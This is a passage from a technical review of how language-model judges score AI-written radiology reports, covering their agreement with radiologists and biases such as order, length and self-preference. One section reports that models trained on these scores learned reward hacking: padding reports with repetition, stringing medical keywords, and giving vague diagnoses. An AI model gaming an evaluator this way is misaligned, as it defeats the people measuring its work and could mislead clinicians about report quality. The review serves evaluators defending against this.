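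GREEN's error count agrees with radiologists far better than other metrics do on RadEval, where radiologists counted errors, but agrees poorly on RaTE-Eval, where they gave an overall score. A plain count cannot reflect that two errors are less serious in a report with twenty findings than in one with three. The evaluator should therefore choose a test set whose grades resemble those the judge will have to produce.

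### Possible reasons for the gap

Most of CRIMSON's drop probably comes from the test set, since GREEN's tau also fell. CRIMSON's average tau fell by about 0.42, from 0.67 over the four ReXVal groups to 0.24 over the three models on RadEval. GREEN's fell by about 0.34, from 0.65 to 0.31. Three models' drafts of the same findings are likely to be closer in quality than four reports about other patients, and so harder to rank.

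The underlying language model may explain part of what remains. Baharoon and colleagues built CRIMSON around GPT-5.2, but Bologna and colleagues ran it only with other models. CRIMSON's many steps and detailed rules may be too much for a small model like GPT-4.1 mini. But CRIMSON had its worst result on RadEval with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not a small model.

CRIMSON's rules also apply only to chest X-rays, which could lower its values on RaTE-Eval's brain MRIs and abdominal ultrasounds, but this cannot explain its low values on RadEval, which contains only chest X-rays. Missing patient context could lower its values on both sets. Bologna and colleagues describe both as pairs of reports with grades and don't mention the patient's age or the reason for the examination. If the judge lacked this information, it had no basis for classifying a calcified aorta as normal or abnormal for the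 patient.

Finally, researchers tend to find that their own method is best. CRIMSON and VERT each came first in the papers that introduced them. In *ClinFusion* (2026), six radiologists assessed reports on 300 X-rays and CTs, and the developers' score came first of eleven, with a tau of 0.51. *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.97 for its new score on CT scans of the heart's arteries, compared with 0.70 for the next best. The researchers set the score's weights using 70 expert-graded cases and tested it on 30 others, but it matched the experts' preference in only 115 of 160 direct comparisons between reports.

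Developers can favor their own method without being dishonest, because they know its settings well, improve it on data like the test data, and usually run competing methods without tuning them. As a sensible precaution, Bologna and colleagues chose VERT's prompt on one half of each test set and checked it on the other. VERT still beat GREEN on the second half, clearly on RaTE-Eval (0.49 against 0.41 with GPT-4.1 mini) and by a small margin on RadEval (0.36 against 0.32).

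The comparison by Schwartz and colleagues is among the most useful because they developed RadRef, which competes with both GREEN and CRIMSON, and so had no reason to favour either. On reports about the same X-ray in ReXVal, they found a tau of 0.48 for CRIMSON and 0.40 for GREEN. In their own study of 100 generated reports, CRIMSON's ordering of reports by false findings matched each of two radiologists' orderings about 76% of the time, compared with 52% and 59% for GREEN. The two scores performed about equally on omissions. CRIMSON's advantage over GREEN therefore extends to some other chest X-ray reports, but it did not appear on RadEval or RaTE-Eval.

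### Newer models, longer reasoning and training

Bologna and colleagues also ran GREEN and VERT on RaTE-Eval with ten language models. With VERT's prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest tau, at 0.46. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored about 0.45. These differences are smaller than the margin of error of about 0.03 (one standard deviation). GPT-5 reached 0.41 and GPT-5 mini only 0.33, less than the older and cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. The small open model Qwen3-30B came last with 0.21. More capable models have appeared since, but these results give little reason to assume they are better judges without testing them.

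Many recent models can reason before they answer, and the user can set how much. Longer reasoning often made them worse judges. The table gives tau for GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
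| GPT-5 | – | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Both Claude models lost more than half of their agreement at the highest reasoning setting, while most of the GPT models changed little. The cause is unclear, but a model that reasons for longer may find more small differences and count more of them as significant, which would lower the scores of reports that radiologists consider good. Qwen3-30B's tau, however, rose from 0.04 without reasoning to 0.29 with it.

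Combining judges helped somewhat. Averaging the VERT scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a tau of 0.48, slightly above the best single model. Averaging their GREEN scores gave 0.42, worse than Opus alone. A linear regression did best, reaching 0.51 with VERT. It was fitted to 500 expert-graded reports to weight each model's score, error counts and matched findings. This gain of about 0.05 over the best single model requires paying for three models and having hundreds of graded reports.

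Training a judge on expert grades helped more. After training on RaTE-Eval's other reports, Qwen3-30B rose from last place to a tau of 0.58, the highest in the study, but its tau on RadEval was only 0.19. It had probably learned how RaTE-Eval's experts use their scale, and perhaps what their reports look like, more than how to recognise a dangerous error.

VERT's agreement also varied with the type of scan. With GPT-4.1, tau was 0.56 for CT, 0.53 for X-rays, 0.46 for MRI and 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels. By body region, it ranged from 0.65 for the spine to 0.14 for the neck, but there were only 19 spine reports and 11 neck reports. A hospital that wants to use VERT on neck reports has almost no evidence of how well it works there and should collect its own grades.

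### Ranking well and counting badly

A judge can rank reports well and still miscount their errors. On RadEval, most judges counted too many significant errors in reports where the radiologists found fewer than six, and too few in reports where the radiologists found more. Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge, because reports with very high human counts include some in which a radiologist counted too many errors, and a correct count for those would look too low.

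Bologna and colleagues also checked each kind of error separately. The judges' counts agreed fairly well with the radiologists' for false findings and omissions (tau between 0.52 and 0.59), but less well for wrong locations, wrong severities and the two kinds of comparison error (tau between 0.26 and 0.47). These last four kinds are rarer, so the estimates are less certain, but a wrong location can mean the wrong side of the chest. VERT's prompt improved agreement on locations by 48% over GREEN's, although both prompts define the error categories in the same words.

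### A test against the image

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists grade reports against the X-rays instead of relying on a reference report. One model generated ten reports for each of 97 studies. For each of 12 categories of finding, the radiologists recorded whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report was accurate about it. A report was admissible if it was accurate about every relevant category. Of the generated reports, 39.4% were admissible, and 30 of the 97 original reports were not.

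The researchers then calculated 14 automatic scores, using those original reports as references. GREEN had the highest Spearman correlation with admissibility, at 0.70, followed by RadCliQ at 0.48, BERTScore at 0.47 and RadGraph F1 at 0.37. CheXbert F1 had a slightly negative correlation, at −0.13. The researchers did not test CRIMSON or VERT.

This is encouraging for GREEN, because it came first in a study by people who had not developed it, even though almost a third of the references were faulty. But the researchers averaged the ten reports on each X-ray before calculating these correlations. The 0.70 therefore reflects how well GREEN identifies the X-rays that the model handled well overall. An evaluator can't use it to estimate how often GREEN would pick the better of two drafts for the same patient. The cases were also not a random sample, since the radiologists worked through as many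 as they had time for. Kontogeorgis and colleagues recommend automatic scores for large-scale screening, with a smaller set of expert grades to check that the scores still track what matters.

### Planting errors in correct reports

An evaluator can also test the judge without expert grades, by having a language model insert a known error into a correct report and checking whether the judge finds it. This is cheap and can supply hundreds of examples of an error that is rare in real drafts, such as a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side.

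Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to introduce one, two or three significant errors into RaTE-Eval's reference reports. All the errors in a report were of one kind, either false findings or omissions. GPT-4.1 then checked whether each altered report was medically plausible, and rewrote it up to five times if it was not. An expert read 100 of the final reports and found 6 implausible.

The judges found most of the false findings. With GPT-4.1 mini, the tau between inserted and counted errors was about 0.9 for false findings and 0.75 for omissions. When a report lacked two or three findings, all the judges undercounted the omissions. Omissions may be harder to detect because the judge has to notice that a sentence in the reference has no counterpart, whereas a false finding appears in the report being judged. A judge's count of omissions is therefore probably too low for models that leave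 out a lot, so the worst of these models will look better than they are.

Inserted errors show only whether a judge detects real mistakes, and a judge that penalized every difference would pass that test. Li and colleagues therefore had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produce 200 report pairs with a dangerous difference and 200 with a harmless one, and clinicians reviewed all the pairs. One dangerous change turned a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one. A harmless change moved the tip of a breathing tube from within 1 cm of the carina to within 0.9 cm. A good score should be low for the dangerous pairs and high for the harmless ones.

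| Score (0 to 100) | Dangerous difference | Harmless difference |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |

Four of these six scores were higher for the dangerous reports, and GREEN was almost the same for both kinds. Li and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by leaving a lot of unchanged text around each dangerous change and often cutting the harmless pairs down to the altered passage. This particularly affects GREEN, whose score rises with the number of matched findings. If GREEN's judge detects one dangerous error in a report with three matched findings, the score is 3/4, close to the average in the table. A harmless pair with one finding scores either 1 or 0, so an average of 0.75 would mean that the judge wrongly flagged about one in four. GREEN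 may therefore detect dangerous errors better than the table suggests, but each error still lowers the score less when the report contains more correct findings.

In a smaller test with four reports at each level of severity, every score rose from the level with several separate errors to the level with a contradiction within the report. One altered report stated that a catheter had been removed and later described the same catheter as badly placed. GREEN's error categories, which come from ReXVal, do not include contradictions within a report.

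Planted errors may also be less clinically significant than intended. *RadMatch* used a language model to rewrite 100 chest and abdominal CT reports three times each, inserting up to seven errors, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each of the 300 rewritten reports without knowing where the errors were. They recorded 1,582 errors in 600 readings and rated only 29% of them as significant. On average they recorded 70% to 84% as many errors as the language model had inserted, and some of the errors they recorded may have been accidental changes from the rewriting.

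A judge that reported every planted error as significant would get full marks from the designer but poor marks from these radiologists. Planted errors are also made up by a language model, while a report-writing model makes its own mistakes, such as taking a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. An evaluator can use planted errors to find out what a judge misses, and should add harmless rewrites to see what it wrongly penalises. To estimate how the judge will perform in practice, the evaluator still needs real drafts from the models under test, preferably several for each image, graded by at least two radiologists who have seen the image.

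## Systematic errors of language-model judges

A judge can agree fairly well with radiologists overall and still favour one kind of report for reasons unrelated to quality. These errors don't cancel out over many cases, so a larger test set only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time (cited in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026). They also found that the order and length of the answers affected the judges' decisions, and that judges favoured their own text (cited in *Who Judges Matters*, 2026). Newer models still have these biases, but their strength and sometimes their direction vary by model.

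### Order of presentation

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models as judges. A hospital can run such models on its own computers. The judges compared 35 pairs of German discharge summaries, each pairing one written by a doctor with one written by Qwen3-235B. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. All six judges agreed with clinicians less often when the doctor's summary came second. For MedGemma, agreement fell from 54% to 30%.

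Other judges favour the second text. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the verdicts on a set of news summaries that changed when the two texts were swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 908 verdicts, choosing whichever text came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 142, choosing the second text both times in 68 cases and the first in 38.

It is unclear why a judge favours one position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the effect is strongest when the two texts are close in quality, so position may decide the judgement when content does not. This particularly affects developers comparing two versions of the same model. In *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, a judge compared answers that one model had given to the same medical question. It favoured the answer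 in the second position, although neither position had an advantage in content.

To measure the effect, an evaluator can show the judge every pair in both orders. Suppose that models X and Y each write a report for 100 patients, and the judge makes these choices (the numbers are invented):

| The judge's two choices | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Model X's report both times | 40 |
| Model Y's report both times | 20 |
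| The first report both times | 5 |
| The second report both times | 35 |

When X's report comes first, X wins 40 + 5 = 45 comparisons and loses 55. When X's report comes second, X wins 40 + 35 = 75 and loses 25. An evaluator who used only one order could therefore conclude that X is better or that it is worse, depending on the order.

The 60 pairs in which the judge chose the same report in both orders show its real preference. It chose X's report in 40 of them and the other model's in 20. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The other 40 pairs show the order effect. The judge chose whichever report came second in 35 of them and whichever came first in 5. Random wavering would produce about equal numbers of each, so it may explain around 10 of these pairs but not the other 30. The evaluator can report 40 wins, 20 losses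 and 40 ties for X.

*DIAL* (2026) discusses a more formal version, a statistical model of paired comparisons with a term for display order. In the example, X's log-odds of winning are ln(45/55) = −0.20 when it is shown first and ln(75/25) = 1.10 when it is shown second. The average, 0.45, measures the preference for X and corresponds to X winning 61% of comparisons if order had no effect. Half the difference, 0.65, measures the effect of position.

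Grading one report at a time does not entirely avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that these scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible grades and the criteria. An evaluator can test for this by reversing those lists.

### Length

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) compared five judges with six clinicians on about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the estimated odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an answer with a 50% chance of a higher rating, the extra length would raise that chance to 55% with the clinicians and 77% with Gemini.

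Some of this advantage may be justified, because longer answers can contain more useful information. But every judge except GPT-5 rated irrelevant content more leniently than the clinicians did, which suggests that judges also penalize padding too little.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations by adding filler to a text. On its scale, where positive values mean a preference for the longer version, Llama 3.3 scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. Both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still preferred a complete text to one that had been cut short. A preference for length is therefore common but not inevitable. Judges that take images as well as text also prefer longer texts, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them even more sensitive to length than to order.

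The evaluator can pad some reports and have the judge grade them again. For example, report A from the earlier example could gain the sentence "There is a moderate amount of fluid in the right pleural space", which repeats what the report already states. Its correctness grade should stay the same and its conciseness grade should fall. If padding report B, which has the fluid on the wrong side, raises its grade above that of the original report A, the judge is unsafe for comparing models that write reports of different lengths.

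### Preference for the judge's own kind of text

Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could recognise and favour their own news summaries. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, two older Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own text.

The largest medical test is *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. A model's own answer may really be the best, so Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

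| Model | Own answer ranked above a competitor's | Places higher than the other judges ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |
| Average of all eight | – | 1.22 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but most of the other judges also nearly always ranked Claude's answer first. Qwen 3.8 usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, though a little higher than the other judges ranked them.

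The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer. If every judge moves its own answer up by d places, it pushes the other seven down by d/7 on average. The comparison then gives d + d/7, so an average of 1.22 corresponds to a real shift of about 1.07 places.

Hiding the models' names did not reduce the preference, which was on average 0.09 places smaller when the judges could see the names. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. The most likely cause is familiarity. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher ratings to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge finds easy to predict, as a model's own writing usually is. Radiology reports are short and formulaic, which may leave less room for a recognisable style, but this study tested answers to questions, not reports.

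Some judges do not favour answers from their own family of models. In the Rwandan study, the odds of a higher rating were multiplied by 1.66 when Gemini judged answers from its own family, and by 0.79 when MedGemma did. The clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians by a factor of 2.65, a stronger bias than that of any judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for three families of models after subtracting the human ratings and the average effect of the other judges.

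Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges prefer text written by any language model, but their evidence has other possible explanations. They rely partly on verdicts that changed from the doctor's summary to the model's when the order of the two was swapped. The judges' agreement with clinicians fell after the swap, which suggests that the doctor's summary had moved from first place to second. If so, a judge that changed its verdict in this way had picked the first text both times, which is an order effect. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, chose the model's summary in 33.7% of comparisons, while the clinicians chose it in 7.4%. Frequent guessing could also explain this gap, because it would move the judge's rate closer to 50%.

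An evaluator can check for self-preference by having judges from other developers grade the same reports. Suppose a GPT judge gives GPT's reports an average of 0.75 and a competitor's 0.70, while another developer's judge gives them 0.68 and 0.70 (invented numbers). GPT leads by 0.05 with its own judge and trails by 0.02 with the other, so the apparent self-preference is 0.07. The evaluator compares gaps instead of raw scores because a lenient judge would raise both models' scores.

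This check is especially relevant for MedGemma, which writes reports and is also the basis of CRIMSON's small judge. Qi and colleagues avoided the most direct conflict, a model judging its own reports, by choosing DeepSeek, which had written none of the reports in their comparison. They call DeepSeek an impartial judge, but it could still favour long reports.

### Leniency and bunched scores

Judges also differ in strictness. In the Rwandan study, the odds of a rating higher than the clinicians' were 5.81 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 with GPT-5. A judge that is equally lenient with every report still ranks them correctly, but it would let too many through under a rule such as "accept reports rated at least 4 out of 5".

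Leniency is a bigger problem when it varies by criterion. Pakull and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b's grades with clinicians' grades for summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports. On a five-point scale, the judge's grades were on average 1.31 points higher than the clinicians' for succinctness and 0.66 higher for accuracy, but 0.48 lower for thoroughness. An evaluator who used this judge could easily overlook wordy or inaccurate summaries.

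Scores can also be so similar that they carry little information. In the Rwanda study, nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although local clinicians saw problems in some. Judges can also fail to distinguish between criteria. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of judges graded summaries on four qualities. Their grades correlated at 0.87 with the experts' grades for the same quality and at 0.85 with those for the other qualities. The judges had mostly graded their overall impression of each summary, though part of the overlap may arise because good summaries tend to be good in every respect.

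Evaluators can include some unmarked reports that they know are bad. These could be report B, a report on another patient, and a "normal" template for a patient with a tension pneumothorax. Evaluators should also include correct reports, to catch false alarms. When Pakull and colleagues had judges look for serious errors in letters to cancer patients, the share found ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt. The setup that found 90% also raised many false alarms.

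### Why GPT-4 found more discrepancies than radiologists

A judge can also be too strict. Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *From Revisions to Insights*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare two versions of a report and list the discrepancies. On 50 pairs from ReXVal, it listed significantly more than the radiologists had, both in total and among clinically significant discrepancies. Its counts correlated with theirs at 0.59 for all discrepancies and 0.58 for clinically significant ones. We can't tell from these correlations whose counts are right, because a judge that listed exactly twice as many discrepancies as the radiologists would have a correlation of 1.

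Lyo and colleagues think it more likely that GPT-4 counted the same problem several times than that it was more thorough. If a report misses a stroke that is pressing on nearby brain tissue, a radiologist may count one discrepancy, while GPT-4 might list the stroke, the pressure, the changed impression and the missing recommendation separately.

Their other test supports this. GPT-4 listed 149 discrepancies in 50 pairs of invented neuroradiology reports, while three neuroradiologists counted about 122 on average. The neuroradiologists called only about 3 of GPT-4's entries false, but their instructions were not to count repetitions or changes of wording as false. So at least 24 entries were, in their view, neither false nor separate discrepancies. GPT-4 also tended to overrate severity. For instance, it classed a missed old rib fracture as a major discrepancy, the category for errors that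 could cause immediate or irreparable harm.

To settle the question for ReXVal, radiologists would have to check GPT-4's list against the image. They could mark each entry as a real and separate discrepancy, part of another entry, a harmless difference or a mistake. If many entries were real discrepancies that the first radiologists had missed, that would show that GPT-4 was more thorough.

Harmless changes are an easier way to test this, because a judge that is only thorough should detect them without labelling them significant. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on the 200 dangerous and 200 harmless report pairs that Li and colleagues had created. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four of these models classified correctly.

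| Model | Dangerous difference | Harmless difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |

These models are very good at noticing significant errors, but all except Claude often treat harmless differences as significant. Suppose GPT-5.1 checks 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a significant error and 900 differ harmlessly from the reference. At these rates, it would flag about 99 of the reports with significant errors and 518 of the harmless ones, so only 16% of the flagged reports would contain a significant error. The true figure may be higher, because the published scoring rule seems to give a judge no credit for a harmless pair if it lists no differences at all.

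Lu and colleagues also tried asking the models for the differences first and their severity second. With this approach, GPT-5.1 classified 69.5% of the harmless pairs correctly, but Claude's accuracy fell to 51.0%.

### Variation between runs

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and one different word early in the reply can change the verdict. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Lyo and colleagues set it to zero, which should make replies nearly repeatable, but GPT-4's discrepancy counts still varied. Over five repeats, the intraclass correlation coefficient was 0.69, and the standard deviation was about 35% of the average count, or roughly one discrepancy for a report with three. Much of the variation seemed to occur because GPT-4 sometimes split one problem into several entries.

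Averaging reduces this noise. If one run has a coefficient of 0.69, the average of five runs would have a coefficient of 5 × 0.69 / (1 + 4 × 0.69), or about 0.92. But averaging cannot remove a bias present in every run. The judges in the Rwandan study agreed closely with their own earlier ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.85) but much less with the clinicians (0.24).

The evaluator can repeat the whole evaluation three to five times and measure how much each model's average score varies. A lead smaller than this variation does not clearly show that one model is better.

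### Sensitivity to the prompt

Rewording VERT's prompt barely changed its agreement with radiologists, as described earlier, but changing how the judge calculates the score can change agreement a lot. In one experiment from *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, GPT-4.1 mini had a tau of 0.37 with VERT's prompt on half of RadEval's expert set. When the prompt required a scoring formula instead, tau fell to 0.08.

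More detailed instructions can also make judges agree less with clinicians. When Pakull and colleagues added the definitions used to train the human raters, every judge's scores on the five-point scales moved further from the clinicians'. They suspect that the definitions override the model's existing interpretation of words such as "thorough". Adding worked examples instead of definitions improved all six judges on paired comparisons but made one of them miss more errors in the patient letters, and no prompt was best for all three tasks.

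*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that an evaluator has to vary a judge's instructions to learn how much the judge depends on them. A reasonable check is to write three versions of the prompt with the same meaning and see whether the ranking of the tested models changes. The evaluator should then settle on a prompt before the main comparison, because someone who chooses it afterwards could pick the one that favors a particular model.

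### Confident phrasing

A judge may also give higher grades to reports that sound confident. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for radiology reports. The closest evidence is the more general conclusion of the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) that judges often confuse surface features with real quality.

The effect of confident wording on a judge's score is hard to isolate because certainty is part of a report's meaning. A judge should react when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", so the evaluator needs a change that adds only emphasis. For example, if a report describes an 8 mm nodule on a CT that shows none, the evaluator can change "there is an 8 mm nodule" to "there is clearly an 8 mm nodule". The claim is still false, so its score should not rise.

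### When the reference is wrong

A judge can pass all these checks and still prefer the worse model if the reference reports contain mistakes. Suppose the references miss a significant abnormality in 10% of patients. Model P reports every abnormality correctly, while Model Q has learned from similar reports and misses exactly what the radiologists missed. A judge that compares the texts perfectly will record a false finding for P in 10% of patients and none for Q. Swapping the texts, padding them or repeating the comparison will not reveal the problem, because the judge still compares only the two texts.

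A language model's own medical knowledge rarely helps it detect errors in a reference report. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. Judges often ignored the reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training, and their grades became unreliable. A radiology judge might similarly notice a medically impossible reference, but it cannot determine from general knowledge whether a particular patient has a nodule, so it has to trust the reference.

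Judges can rely heavily on reference text in the prompt even when they could in principle work out the answer themselves. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two small open models on calculations about solar cells. With the correct answer in the prompt, the better model agreed with the true verdict 88% of the time. Without it, neither model could reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For radiology reports, the evaluator should have radiologists check a sample of cases against the image, including some where the judge found no errors.

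### Models that learn to please the judge

Developers also use judges to train models and to choose between versions. The model can then learn whatever raises its score, including ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the report-writing model CheXagent to generate four reports for each X-ray and scored them with GREEN. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring report to the lowest-scoring one. With the settings that gave the best GREEN score, the average report grew from 56 to 140 words, mostly through repetition, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.

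Repeating matched findings could raise a report's score under GREEN's formula. If report B mentioned both of its matched findings twice and the judge counted each mention, the report's score would rise from 0.67 to 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80, even though it would still place the fluid on the wrong side.

Hein and colleagues therefore divided the GREEN score by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's whenever the report was longer. Choosing the settings by this adjusted score reduced the average report length to 69 words. But the correction is crude, because a perfect report twice as long as the reference would score only 0.5.

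Hein and colleagues then checked the new models with CheXbert, which was not used in training. The average CheXbert F1 rose by 7% after training with GREEN and by 12% after training with BERTScore, even though BERTScore is usually much worse at recognising clinical errors. They suggest that the model may have exploited GREEN's weaknesses more than BERTScore's. With the newer CheXagent-2, however, training with GREEN did slightly better on CheXbert than training with BERTScore. Reports grew only from 47 to 61 words, close to the length of the references.

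Other scores can be gamed in different ways. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on RadGraph F1 led to very short reports and improved no other score. *REVA-PO* (2026) shows that strings of medical keywords can raise RadGraph F1 even when the text makes little sense. Models in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) learned to add rare diseases to every case and give vague diagnoses that could match many answers.

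Choosing between finished models has a similar effect. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions whose average scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.04 above the true value on average. Testing the winner on new cases corrects this error, but not a judge's bias toward long reports, which will also affect the new scores. The developer should therefore evaluate the final model with a different judge that was not used in training or selection, and have radiologists read a sample of its reports.

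## Scoring a report from the image when no reference exists

No reference report exists when a hospital checks a draft before a radiologist corrects it, or when a developer monitors a model in daily use. Even when a reference exists, it may omit the same findings as the draft, and comparing the two texts will not reveal those omissions. Lim and colleagues show an emergency case from Seoul in which the radiologist and the models Lingshu and MedVersa all failed to report fluid on both sides of the chest that was visible on the X-ray.

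A reference-free metric scores the generated report against the image. It usually relies on a VLM to interpret the image, so the VLM's mistakes can make the score wrong. RadRef (Schwartz et al., November 2026) is a detailed example for chest X-rays.

### How RadRef works

RadRef describes both the X-ray and the report with the same vocabulary of 69 findings. For each finding, the VLM MedGemma-27B answers whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. If the probabilities of "yes" to these questions are p and a, RadRef's belief in the finding is (p + 1 − a) / 2. A model that tends to answer "yes" to everything has similar values for p and a, so the belief stays near 1/2, which indicates uncertainty.

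A second VLM, RadVLM-7B, then writes five descriptions of the X-ray without being asked about any particular finding. If four of the five mention an effusion, RadRef raises its belief score for an effusion to at least 0.8. When the first VLM supports both a specific finding and a broader term for it, RadRef keeps only the specific one to avoid counting the same abnormality twice.

Next, the language model GPT-4o-mini labels each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the report. "Possible effusion" counts as an assertion, and "lungs are clear" counts as a denial of every finding it rules out.

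RadRef scores these statements with the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. It treats an assertion as a forecast of 1, a denial as 0 and silence as 1/2. If the belief in a finding is b, the expected squared error is 1 − b for an assertion, b for a denial and 1/4 for silence. Each statement earns the amount by which it reduces the error compared with silence:

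- An assertion earns 1/4 − (1 − b), or b − 3/4.
- A denial earns 1/4 − b.
- Silence earns 0.

An assertion therefore gains credit only when the belief is above 3/4, and a denial only when it is below 1/4. In between, a report scores best by not mentioning the finding. This penalizes reasonable hedging. For example, a report that mentions "possible pneumonia" when the belief is 0.6 loses 0.15.

RadRef weights each finding by its relevance to the reason for the examination. GPT-4o-mini rates relevance at one of five levels, from 1 down to 0.1, and RadRef squares the rating, so a directly relevant finding counts 100 times as much as an unrelated one. Two more factors reduce a finding's contribution when the belief is close to 1/2. Finally, RadRef divides the total by the approximate maximum possible for that X-ray. Omitting a finding carries no separate penalty, but the report gets no credit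 for it.

### The nodule in report C

Report C in the earlier example repeats the reference and adds a nodule. Suppose RadRef's belief in the nodule is 0.9 (the beliefs in this example are invented). C then earns 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 for mentioning it. If the belief is 0.2, C loses 0.55. Reports A and B do not mention a nodule, so they earn 0 for it either way.

This calculation of whole scores assumes that the belief is 0.95 for an effusion and 0.05 for a pneumothorax, that all three findings are equally relevant, and that the free descriptions change nothing. It leaves out the calcification for simplicity. The two factors for uncertainty are |2b − 1| and √|b − 1/2|, where b is the belief. The effusion therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.9 × √0.45, or 0.121, and so does the denial of a pneumothorax. With a belief of 0.9, the nodule contributes 0.15 × 0.8 × √0.4, or 0.076. The maximum leaves out the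 square roots, so it is 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.48, and C scores (0.121 + 0.121 + 0.076) / 0.48, or 0.66.

| Report | Belief in nodule 0.9 | Belief in nodule 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A (correct, in other words) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| B (fluid on the wrong side) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C (additional nodule) | 0.66 | 0.16 |

If the VLM detects the nodule, C scores higher than the reference, which cannot happen when the reference is the standard. But RadRef ignores side, severity and changes over time, so B scores as well as the reference despite putting the fluid on the wrong side. Report A is safe but scores half as high as B because it does not rule out a pneumothorax.

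Routine denials also affect the scores a lot in a real case from Schwartz and colleagues. The radiologist's report gained only 0.01 for noting an effusion that MAIRA-2's report missed, while both reports gained 0.08 for ruling out a pneumothorax. The radiologist's report still scored higher overall, at 0.20 against 0.04.

### Agreement with radiologists

Schwartz and colleagues first tested RadRef on ReXVal, comparing only reports on the same X-ray. The table gives the percentage of report pairs that each score ranked in the same order as the radiologists, excluding pairs that the score tied.

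| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |

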